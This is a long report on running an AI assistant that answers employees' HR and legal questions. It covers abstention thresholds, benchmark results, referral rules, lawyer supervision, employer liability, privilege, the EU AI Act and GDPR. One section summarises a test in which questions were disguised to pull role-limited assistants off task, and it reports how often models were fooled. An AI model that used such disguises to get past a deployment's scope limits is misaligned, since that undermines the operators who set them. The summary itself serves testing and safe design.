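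The bounds in the table are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which Dong and Shinnou calculate from the exact probabilities of getting so few errors. They also test a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound:

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of answers let through, and γ is the accepted chance of failure divided by the number of thresholds, or 5% / 3. The Hoeffding bound for the middle threshold is 6.1%, so a company that used this bound would reject all three thresholds.

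Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven small, older models with general quiz questions. For each question they took ten answers from the model and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They split the data at random 100 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On one quiz, with a 5% error limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% if it answered everything. For a weaker model, Vicuna-7B, the method found a threshold in only one of the 100 splits, and there 5.7% of the answers it let through were wrong, slightly over the limit. In the other 99 splits, the method returned no threshold because none was good enough.

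They tested no limit below 5%, and certifying a lower one takes a lot of data. To certify a 2% limit at a single threshold with 95% confidence, the company needs at least 149 checked answers with no errors. For a 0.1% limit, it needs 2,995. If employees ask ten dismissal questions a month, collecting that many would take 25 years.

The guarantee covers the average across all answers sent, whereas Chow's rule applies to each question. In the table, moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds 200 answers, of which 13 (6.5%) are wrong. By Chow's rule, those 200 questions should go to a person even if the overall average were acceptable. The average can also combine very reliable answers about notice periods with poor ones about bonuses, which is a reason to calibrate each subject separately where there are enough questions.

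### Why the guarantee expires

The mathematics assumes that past and future questions are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mixture and that the model hasn't changed in between. Companies often break this assumption. Suppose a new law on carrying over holiday takes effect in January and nobody updates the playbook. The model still retrieves the same entry and gives the same answer with the same score, but the answer that lawyers marked as right in December is now wrong.

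The questions can change too. After the company announces redundancies, employees who used to ask about leave will ask about severance pay, and a threshold set on the earlier questions may not work for the new ones. A model update has a similar effect. Dong and Shinnou didn't test any of these changes, so how quickly the error rate would rise is unknown. But the changes break the assumption their guarantee depends on, so the guarantee no longer holds.

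### When no entry fits

Calibration can only use the doubt a model expresses, and experiments on abstention show that models often express none. The broadest of these experiments, AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports that AbstentionBench found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects where such models do well. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but a company still shouldn't assume that a model which is better at legal reasoning will also be better at declining to answer.

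Demir ran the test that most resembles a question the playbook doesn't cover. It uses the 5,314 excerpts in the test set of CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model has to pick which of five statements describes what the earlier court decided, known as its holding. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the excerpts replaced the correct holding with a similar-sounding one from another case. An assistant faces the same problem when an employee asks about a sabbatical, the playbook has no entry on sabbaticals, and the search returns the entry on unpaid leave.

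Demir tested six ordinary generative models, mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and four "decision models". A decision model is a kind of ready-made classifier that returns a probability for each option and writes no text.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when one was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
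| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Even the most cautious model, Jev, picked a wrong holding in three cases out of ten, and it declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the best balance between these two errors. The decision models have the advantage that a company can adjust their threshold, while each generative model in this test had one fixed level of caution.

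When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person. At the invented company's ratio of 50, the assistant would answer few questions on a task this difficult. Matching a question to a playbook entry is probably easier than telling one court's holding from another's, but nobody has published the equivalent test.

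The probabilities also aren't exact enough for the threshold rule. Jev's probabilities differed from its actual results by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev, which reduced the small model's average gap from 50 points to 2.5. A company could run that model on its own computers, which would be useful for messages about pregnancy or wrongdoing. But a gap of 2.5 points is larger than a threshold of 2%, although the gap may be smaller for the most certain answers. Demir also cites recent studies in which decision models' calibration changed with the wording of the question, and in which Jev remained confident after the researchers withheld every relevant fact.

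### Missing facts and contradictory facts

An employee's message can also be incomplete or contradictory. Sadowski and Chudziak made faulty versions of 91 short US tax cases. In 78 versions they removed a number needed for the calculation, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 they added a sentence that contradicts another, for example that a couple files jointly when the text also says they file separately. They asked six models to return the tax due, or "null" if the facts didn't settle it.

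Four of the six models did well on the undamaged cases, with 89% to 97% of their answers within 10% of the correct amount. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did badly even on those, perhaps because the answer format left them no room to work through the calculations. The table covers the four accurate models.

| Model | Abstained when a fact was missing | Abstained when facts conflicted | Flagged the conflict when asked to check |
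|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |

In 63% to 76% of cases where facts conflicted, these models returned the amount they would have given without the added sentence. But when Sadowski and Chudziak gave the same model the same case in a separate step and asked it only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, it flagged at least three quarters of the contradictions.

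They used this check to withhold the answer whenever it flagged a contradiction. This raised the share of contradictory cases in which the assistant abstained to between 71% and 83% across all six models. It also lowered accuracy on the undamaged cases by at most 5.1 percentage points and required one extra call to the model per question.

Asking a model the same question three times was a poor substitute, since disagreement between the runs revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the models ran on settings that produce little variation. But it suggests a weakness in methods that measure certainty by repeating the question, because a model that ignores a contradiction in the same way every time will look certain.

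The check was no use for finding missing facts. It reported a missing fact in 80% of the undamaged cases, because a strict reader can always ask for one more detail. A first-line assistant that referred every question the check flagged for a missing fact would refer nearly everything. The playbook's required variables are a better way to find missing facts.

The check was also weaker where the conflict depended on a legal rule. It caught 95% to 97% of contradictions about joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those where a taxpayer had a child and "no dependents", because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions. Employment questions contain many conflicts that depend on legal rules, such as a "contractor" who works fixed hours under a manager.

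### Staying in role and knowing when to escalate

A first-line assistant also has to notice when a request is outside its job. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Lei, Gumma and colleagues gave models instructions for 21 narrow roles, including an HR helper, and asked them general exam questions unrelated to the role. They also had another model rewrite each question to look as if it belonged to the role's subject.

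| Model | Accepted questions within its role | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The two best models' strong results don't show that the problem is solved, because the test is easier than the task a company's assistant faces. An exam question is plainly outside HR, but a company's assistant must also recognise HR questions that it lacks the authority to answer, such as one about dismissal.

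One mistake also led to others. After Llama 3.3, in the HR role, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions in the next message fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. It seems sensible to have the classifier judge each message on its own as well as in context, so that an early mistake doesn't carry over. Adding a reminder of the role after each message raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it should have answered, so a company has to test this fix on its own model.

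Lei and colleagues also compared Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models with reasoning refused 50% of plain off-topic questions and those without refused 74%, which fits the AbstentionBench finding. But the group without reasoning included an extra, larger model. The effect also evidently varies by model, since Qwen-3 30B did much better with reasoning.

In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested whether models can choose between complying with a request, refusing it and escalating it to someone with more authority. They built 600 scenarios from public reports on aviation, law enforcement and emergency management, with none from a legal or HR desk. They wrote each request in four tones: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and claiming that everyone else does it.

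Eight models, none of them among the newest, chose correctly in 59% of cases on average when they answered alone. They escalated only 3.8% of the requests they should have handled themselves, but a low rate of needless escalation doesn't always mean good judgement. Qwen-2.5-7B never escalated needlessly, yet it chose correctly in only 41% of cases because it agreed to far too many requests.

Sheshanarayana and Magar then split the judgement between three specialist agents, which assessed policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and had a fourth agent make the final decision. Accuracy fell to 55%, and needless escalation rose to 28%. With some models, a single specialist's vote to escalate often outweighed the other two. The share of scenarios that got the same decision in all four tones also fell, from 84% to 73%. Adding agents therefore isn't a reliable way to improve routing. The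 effect of tone also matters for a first-line assistant, because a manager who writes "the director has already approved this, I need it today" hasn't changed what the assistant is allowed to answer.

### What to fix and what to leave to the model

The experiments support using fixed rules when software can check the condition exactly or when an error would be so serious that nobody could verify the threshold, and letting a model decide when the difficulty is in the wording or when errors are minor enough to measure.

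| Referral decision | What should make it |
|---|---|
| The country has no entry, a required fact is missing, or a figure is outside the approved range | A fixed rule |
| The HR record shows a dismissal notice, or leave that nobody has approved yet | A fixed rule |
| The question is about dismissal, harassment or wrongdoing | A classifier to recognise the subject, and a fixed rule to refer it |
| The message mentions a pregnancy, an illness or a complaint in passing | A classifier, with a fixed rule to refer |
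| The message contradicts itself | A separate checking step |
| An entry fits the question, or none does | The model, with a second model that has to agree |
| A routine answer is certain enough to send | A threshold calibrated on past questions |

A model should be able to add a referral but never to cancel one that a fixed rule requires. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a similar order, in which a source must apply in the right country and have enough legal authority before the system considers confidence. A close match in wording can't make up for a failure on either. Sarker has tried the design only in a simulation with made-up decisions, so the argument for it is theoretical.

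Checks that can only add referrals will produce more needless ones. Suppose a new classifier caught half of the invented company's 70 missed referrals and wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,430 questions that the assistant is right to answer. Specialists would receive about 107 more questions a month, which would cost about £3,200 at £30 each, or £91 for every missed referral caught. That is well worth paying if a missed referral costs anything like £1,500.

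Thresholds should also expire when a law, an entry or the model changes. The company should then go back to referring the affected questions until lawyers have checked enough new answers to set a new threshold. For a 2% limit, that means at least 149 answers, or more if any are wrong.

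## Who answers for the advice, and what does the law require?

The invented company's own lawyers approve its playbook entries and decide which questions its assistant must refer. An employee who asks the assistant about her contract therefore gets the other party's view of it, perhaps without realising. If that view is wrong, her employer will usually be responsible for it, whether the mistake came from a lawyer, an HR specialist or the model.

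### The company is the client

Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' body. Primerus, a network of law firms, explains that under Rule 1.13(a) a lawyer employed by an organisation represents the organisation. Paragraph (f) of the ABA's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) requires the lawyer to tell an employee who the client is once the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the organisation's interests are adverse to the employee's.

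Rule 4.3 covers people who have no lawyer of their own. Missouri's version, in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules*, bars a lawyer from giving such a person any legal advice except to find a lawyer, if the person's interests conflict or might reasonably conflict with the client's. The official comment explains that people with little experience of the law may mistake a lawyer for a neutral authority on it.

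The standard of a reasonable possibility of conflict is easily met. An employee and the company want the same thing when she asks where to find her holiday balance, but their interests conflict if she asks whether she must repay her bonus if she resigns, because the company loses whatever she keeps.

These rules bind lawyers, not software, and no regulator appears to have applied them to a first-line assistant. The reason for them still applies, since an employee may well mistake a fluent answer from a company system for neutral advice. Humiston (2022), writing for Minnesota's bar association, suggests that a lawyer in this position can safely state the client's view of the law, make clear that it is the client's view and that "I am not your lawyer", and advise the person to get their own lawyer.

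In England, an in-house solicitor's client is generally the organisation, not the colleague giving the instructions, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) guidance *Identifying your client when working in-house* (2024). A solicitor may advise a colleague on a personal matter if there is no significant risk of a conflict, but the SRA's example of a possible conflict is advising a colleague on their employment contract.

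English solicitors must also normally tell their client anything they know that is material to the matter, so a colleague can't assume that a conversation is confidential. Lewis Silkin's *New SRA guidance for in-house lawyers* (2025) describes the difficulty when a solicitor acts for both the employer and an employee in a tribunal claim against both, and learns something from one that the other is entitled to know. An employee who tells the assistant that she is thinking of resigning has the same problem, and her message is also a written record.

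The assistant should therefore tell employees whose system it is before they type anything. The invented company could use this notice:

> This is an AI system run by the company. It explains the company's rules and how the company applies them. It does not advise you personally, and the company's lawyers do not act for you. The company keeps a record of what you write, and authorised staff can read it. If you disagree with an answer, you can ask to speak to a person, or get advice from your union, an advice service or your own lawyer.

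People will forget a notice they saw once at login, so the assistant should repeat the sentence about personal advice whenever a question concerns repayments, dismissal or a complaint. It should then refer the question if a trigger applies.

### Legal information and legal advice

Lawyers usually distinguish legal information, which describes a rule in general, from legal advice, which applies it to someone's circumstances. By that test, the assistant gives advice when it tells the German employee that she has 22.5 days of holiday, because it has applied the rule to her leave dates. But HR departments give employees such figures every day, and few people would call that practising law.

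How much the distinction matters depends on the country. US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, but their definitions of practising law differ. In England, anyone may give legal advice, because Parliament reserved only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Germany restricts who may provide legal services in other people's individual cases. An employer explaining its own contracts is arguably dealing with its own affairs, but its German lawyer should confirm that.

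A more practical distinction for a first-line assistant is between stating the company's position and giving an opinion on the employee's rights. The assistant only needs to tell the employee what her employer is going to do, as in "The company will reduce your holiday to 22.5 days". The playbook's approved wording can keep it from adding "You have no right to more than 22.5 days", which would tell her that objecting is pointless.

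This wording doesn't make an incomplete answer safe. In *AI can give you an answer*, Butler (2026) argues from her legal practice that risk usually lies in details the client never mentioned or didn't recognise as important. The experiments with missing facts also suggest this.

### What lawyers must supervise

ABA Model Rule 5.1 makes lawyers with managerial authority responsible for having measures in place to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the professional rules. Rule 5.3 extends this responsibility to help from non-lawyers. Both rules apply to company legal departments as well as law firms. Under Rule 5.3, supervising lawyers can also be responsible for a mistake they didn't make if they knew of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing reasonable about it. Counsel who learns that the holiday entry is out of date and leaves it in use for another month would have a weak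 defence.

The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them and are trained to do so. Lawyers may not leave tasks that need professional judgement entirely to a tool. How much checking an output needs depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

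That example helps a company that wants its AI to answer employees directly, because it accepts prior testing in place of a check on every output. But the ABA was writing about lawyers who receive the output and can notice when a summary looks odd. Applying the example to employees is an inference, and the testing would have to be stricter.

In England, the SRA's code of conduct makes solicitors accountable for the legal work of people they supervise. The code was written for human staff, but the SRA took a similar approach in 2025 when it authorised Garfield, an AI-based law firm for small debt claims. Named solicitors at the firm remain accountable for what the system produces. The SRA recommends that in-house teams use a system for receiving questions, such as a digital portal, so that they can send each question to the right level according to its risk. It warns that without such controls,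 colleagues may rely on casual advice out of context. A first-line assistant could meet that recommendation if it had good referral rules, but without them it would give casual advice faster.

Walker's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* describes what amounts to approval mode for questions about a firm's HR policies. In this mode, lawyers can most easily show that they are meeting their duty to supervise, at least on paper.

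If HR rather than the legal department runs the assistant, the professional rules for lawyers no longer cover most of the people involved, so nobody can discipline an HR manager under Rule 5.3. A lawyer who approved the playbook entries is still responsible for them, but may have no say over the model, the settings or the log. The company also has a weaker claim to keep the chats confidential in a lawsuit. Its liability to the employee barely changes, because the answer comes from her employer either way. The company should therefore name a lawyer who can suspend an entry and who receives every report of a wrong answer.

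### When a wrong answer costs the employer

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns a customer. In November 2022, a man named Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, the chatbot suggested that he buy an ordinary ticket and apply for a partial refund within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow such refunds after the flight.

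He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. According to Information Age's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*, the tribunal found that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. The website also contained the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust. MLT Aikins' *That wasn’t me, that was my chatbot* reports that the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages. Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it.

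A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind courts in England, Germany or California. But lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to look to the business that deploys a chatbot when something goes wrong. It's hard to see why an employer would fare better than an airline, because an employee is no better able than a passenger to tell whether the assistant or the handbook is right.

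No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an employer is liable for its own assistant's wrong answer to an employee. The nearest case is that of Autofit, a company that dismissed an administrative assistant shortly after she had told a colleague what she earned. In its explanation to a state agency, Autofit wrote that she had been told to keep sensitive information confidential. Autofit later blamed ChatGPT for that explanation, but a US labour-board judge rejected the excuse, according to Parsons Behle's *"It Wasn't Me, It Was ChatGPT" Doesn't Fly*. The case is about an employer's own use of a public chatbot, so it supports only the general point that an employer can't pass responsibility to the software.

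Older cases about human HR staff are more useful. In *Lennon v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2004), a personnel officer in London took charge of a policeman's transfer to another force. She didn't warn him that a gap between the two jobs would end his housing allowance. England's Court of Appeal held the police liable because she had assumed responsibility for the matter. She left out an exception, which also causes some of an AI assistant's wrong answers.

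Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled similarly in 2020. It held that an employer has no general duty to protect employees' financial interests, but is liable for the loss if information it chooses to give is not correct, clear and complete. The employee in that case lost his claim because nobody had told him anything about the charge he later had to pay.

Being liable for a statement is different from being bound by it. Suppose the assistant tells the German employee that she has 24 days of holiday left when she has 22.5. If the statement binds the company, she gets 24 days. If the company is only liable for her reliance on the statement, she gets compensation for her loss, such as the cost of changing a booked trip. One mistaken message will rarely change an employment contract, but compensation can still be expensive when the same wrong entry misleads many employees. If 40 English employees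 each lose 15 days of holiday worth £150 a day because they followed the same wrong deadline, the company could owe £90,000.

A promise made to employees generally is more likely to bind the employer. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that promises of job security in a company's handbook could bind the company unless the handbook contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. English courts have also enforced handbook terms, including one on enhanced redundancy pay in *Keeley v Fosroc* (2006). A playbook entry that the assistant presents to hundreds of employees as company policy looks more like a handbook term than like one HR specialist's mistake.

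The rules on US benefit plans are stricter because a federal law, ERISA, makes whoever administers a plan a fiduciary, who must act in its members' interests. In *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), a company persuaded employees to transfer to a new subsidiary by assuring them that their benefits would be safe, although it knew the subsidiary was likely to fail. The subsidiary did fail. The US Supreme Court held that the company had acted as a fiduciary when it misled the employees, and that they could sue for their lost benefits.

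Varity lied, whereas a first-line assistant's errors will usually be unintentional, so *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan* (2010) is a closer comparison. A patient phoned her health plan before an operation and was told that it would pay, but it later refused. The plan's documents were unclear, and it invited members to call with questions without warning them that they couldn't rely on the answers. A federal appeals court allowed her claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed. The judges indicated that a plan with clear documents and properly trained staff wouldn't be liable just because an employee made a mistake. Testing an assistant and correcting its entries would probably serve the same purpose as training staff. ERISA covers health and pension plans but generally not ordinary paid vacation, so it wouldn't apply to the Californian employee's question.

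Contract questions expose the company in another way. If the assistant wrongly tells a salesperson to accept a liability cap of 36 months of fees and the company signs, the customer can normally enforce that cap. The customer never saw the assistant, so nothing on its screen affects the customer's rights. The company might try to recover the loss from the assistant's vendor, but the vendor's contract will probably cap liability too.

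### How much does a disclaimer protect?

A disclaimer mainly affects whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. *Woolley* and *Kenseth* both suggest that a clear warning can help an employer. In England, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its carelessness only where that is reasonable. A disclaimer cannot reduce rights that a statute guarantees, or change whether the law treats a message as notice of a pregnancy or a disability.

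The standard warning, "AI can make mistakes, please check with HR", has another weakness. If employees followed it, specialists would have to confirm all 1,500 direct answers a month. At 20 minutes each, that is 500 hours, the work of about three full-time people, and the company would have no reason to run the assistant. The company therefore relies on employees ignoring the warning, and their lawyers will argue this. The argument gets stronger if the company has closed the HR phone line, as IBM did, because employees then can't reach the people they are told to check with.

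A specific warning is more useful. At the end of the parental leave answer, the assistant could write: "This assumes that your contract continues until you return and that you will not work part-time during the leave. If either is wrong, reply here before you book anything." The employee can check both assumptions herself, and few people will need to reply. She is also less likely to be misled, which protects the company better than any argument about reliance.

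The company shouldn't disclaim responsibility for answers it could easily stand behind. For example, it could promise that employees who rely on an approved answer about holiday won't lose the days if the answer is wrong. For common, low-stakes questions, this may cost less than arguing about who should have checked the answer.

### Can the chats be demanded in a lawsuit?

If an employee sues in the United States, her lawyers can ask for the assistant's log. Prompts and outputs are generally subject to the same disclosure rules as emails, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), and storing them with a vendor doesn't change that. The company can withhold relevant chats only if they have legal protection, such as attorney-client privilege.

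The leading ruling on whether privilege covers AI chats comes from a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used the public version of Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Under the ruling, privilege covers a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, stays confidential, and has legal advice as its purpose. The judge found that Heppner's chats failed at least the first two tests, and probably the third. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to train on the chats and disclose them to others. Heppner had also acted without instructions from his lawyers. The judge wrote that if they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

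A company's own assistant differs on some of these points. The table applies the three tests to such an assistant. The last two columns are predictions because, according to Mondaq's *Does Using AI Waive Attorney-Client Privilege?*, no court has yet ruled directly on a company's private system.

| Test | Heppner's chats | Direct answer from the company's assistant | Draft that a company lawyer approves |
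|---|---|---|---|
| Between client and lawyer | No | Probably not | Yes, if the employee asks on the company's behalf |
| Confidential | No | Probably, if the vendor can't train on or disclose the chats | Probably |
| For legal advice | Probably not | Doubtful for a routine question | Yes for a liability cap, doubtful for the employee's own holiday |

A private system therefore solves only the confidentiality problem. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) likewise advises that a business account can support confidentiality but doesn't create privilege. A salesperson's question about a liability cap is the most likely to be privileged, while an employee's question about her own leave is very unlikely to be. Any privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking her.

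US law also protects work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. Several civil courts have applied this protection more generously than the judge in *Heppner* did. In June 2026, a Texas business court protected most of a businessman's ChatGPT conversations about his company's lawsuit. The court held that a party loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get, according to National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. The day after the Texas ruling, a New York court quashed a demand for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, according to Jones Walker.

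These rulings won't protect most first-line chats, because employees don't ask about notice periods to prepare for a lawsuit. If an employee does have a dispute with the company and uses its assistant to work out her claim, she may be disclosing her thinking to her opponent. The rulings might protect that thinking if she used a public chatbot instead. The notice on the assistant's screen should explain this plainly.

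In England, only certain people in an organisation count as the client for legal advice. The SRA describes them as those authorised to request and receive advice on the client's behalf, and most employees who use a first-line assistant won't be among them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an English tribunal treats uploading privileged material to a public AI tool as placing it in the public domain, and sees less risk in a closed one.

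Managers' questions could do the company the most damage. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* gives the hypothetical example of a supervisor asking a public chatbot how to "document a problem employee before firing her". In a discrimination case, the same question in the company's own log would be just as damaging and easier to find.

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, so it can't avoid this by deleting chats. A US Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 also tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did, as Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Prosecutors should also consider whether it was reasonable to choose a vendor arrangement that stores no prompts or outputs.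 The memo concerns criminal investigations and creates no new legal duties, so it doesn't require the company to keep every question about holiday leave, but it does make keeping no records risky.

### When the EU treats an assistant as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems meant to recruit staff, make decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitor or evaluate workers. Giving legal information to employees isn't on the list. Company help desks also fall outside the Act's separate entry on justice, which concerns courts and dispute resolution.

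What matters is the system's intended use, so a first-line assistant can become high-risk when the company gives it another job. For the German office, the likely results are these:

| What the assistant does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Explains the holiday rule and calculates a balance | Probably not |
| Sends a harassment complaint to a specialist | Probably not |
| Collects details of a weekend job for a person to decide on | Probably not, as a preparatory task |
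| Approves or refuses the weekend job itself | Arguably yes |
| Uses employees' questions to predict who will resign | Yes |

The third row depends on an exception for systems that pose no significant risk and do only narrow or preparatory work. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess things such as their performance or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exception must document why.

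For a high-risk system, the employer would have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed these duties for employment systems until 2 December 2027. The company can use that time to decide whether the assistant should approve weekend jobs.

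Two other rules don't depend on the high-risk list. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that develops its own assistant and runs it under its own name can count as the provider. The Act has also banned most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data since February 2025. An assistant may check an employee's written messages for signs of a dispute, but analysing her voice for anger during a phone call would probably break that rule.

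### Data protection and works councils

The GDPR matters more to an ordinary first-line assistant than the AI Act does, because every logged question is personal data about the employee who asked it. It applies in the German office, and the UK has its own version. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the questions, and consent is a poor one because an employee can rarely refuse her employer freely. A message about a pregnancy or an illness contains health data, which gets extra protection. The company must also have a contract governing how the vendor handles the data, and may have to formally assess the risks before it starts using the assistant.

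An employee can usually get a copy of her own chats by asking, without a lawsuit. The GDPR also restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that the assistant makes without human involvement, such as refusing a leave request. Telling her how much holiday she has left normally isn't such a decision.

The GDPR also requires the company to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete it when the need has passed. The invented company receives 2,000 questions a month, or 24,000 a year, some of them about illness, pregnancy or a manager's conduct. It needs some record of them to trace who received a wrong answer, but not their full text. It could delete the text of routine messages after a few months and keep only the employee's identity, the date, the figures given, and the playbook entry and version for as long as a claim is possible. It would keep messages about a live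 dispute until the dispute ends. It is still unclear how US prosecutors will regard records that a company deleted to comply with European privacy law.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's consent before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts read "designed" to include any system capable of such monitoring. A log of named employees' questions almost certainly qualifies, even if nobody plans to use it for monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer must also inform the council when it plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess the AI at the employer's expense.

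A Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's challenge to the use of ChatGPT at work in 2024, but the employees there used private accounts that the employer couldn't access. The invented company can see everything its employees ask. If its German office has a works council, then before anyone there uses the assistant, the company has to negotiate with the council over who may read the log, for what purpose and for how long.

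## Does a person's check before the answer goes out catch the errors?

Lawyers and HR specialists can test an AI assistant before launch and approve each draft answer before an employee sees it. Both checks catch errors, but in experiments reviewers also accept wrong AI answers, sometimes on questions they would have got right without the AI.

### Testing at Salesforce

The fullest public account of testing in a legal department comes from Salesforce. When its legal team started using AI agents every day, it created the job of agent manager for someone who understands both the law and the agents' risks. The company wanted this person to find safe ways to launch agents instead of refusing them by default, and the agent manager built a testing process for these launches.

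Salesforce's testing starts with a risk and impact score, which the agent manager developed with the department's specialists to decide which questions and processes to test first. Salesforce doesn't explain how it calculates the score. The invented company could multiply the number of questions a month by the share answered wrongly and the cost of a wrong answer. If 200 employees a month ask about notice periods, and 1% get a wrong answer that costs £100, the expected harm is £200 a month. If 20 ask about holiday and parental leave, and 5% get a wrong answer that costs £1,500, the expected harm is £1,500 a month. The lawyers should therefore test the leave answers first, even though fewer employees ask about leave.

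Salesforce then uses teams of experts, which it calls "tiger teams", and acceptance tests, which are used to decide whether a system is good enough to launch. Its acceptance tests check whether the agent's answers are accurate. The agent manager also worked with other departments on standard guardrails and disclaimers.

After launch, automated regression tests run when the model improves, the content changes or the agent takes on more subjects. The review process of Salesforce's AI Council also includes a checkpoint that triggers the testing whenever a planned use relies on legal content. This rule is useful because it covers other departments too. An HR team that adds contract rules to its chatbot, for example, can't skip the legal tests by calling the chatbot an HR tool.

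The process is sensible, but Salesforce publishes no results from it. Its account doesn't give the number of test questions, the error rate, the score an agent needs to pass, or how often the tests delayed a launch. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) at least reports the scale of its testing. More than 10,000 people asked its assistant 26,000 questions in two public pilots, which measured accuracy and safety among other things.

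### A test set for the parental leave question

A company can build its own test set by varying each common question in ways likely to cause errors. The table does this for the German employee's question. The test employee has a permanent contract and 30 days of holiday a year, of which she has taken 15. Her parental leave runs from October through December 2026, and the HR system shows it as approved. For the last row, suppose version 4 of the German entry applies to leave that starts in 2027 or later, and gives employees only 12 months after their return to use their remaining holiday.

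| Version | Message or setting | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I start parental leave in October. Do I lose the holiday I have not taken?" | No. She has 7.5 days left after the reduction, to use by the end of 2028 |
| Badly phrased | "parentel leave from oct, are my leftover days gone or what" | The same figure and deadline |
| Missing the country | The plain question, from an account with no office on record | The assistant asks which office employs her and gives no figure until it knows |
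| Hidden complaint | "I start parental leave in October. My manager says I've let the team down and can forget my holiday. Is he right?" | Referral to the German HR specialist, without a copy to the manager |
| After a rule change | The plain question, asked in January 2027 about leave that starts in February | An answer from version 4, with the 12-month deadline |

The rule change needs a second test, in which an employee who went on leave in October 2026 asks in January 2027. Version 3 still applies to that employee, so an assistant that always uses the newest entry would fail this test even though it would pass the one in the table.

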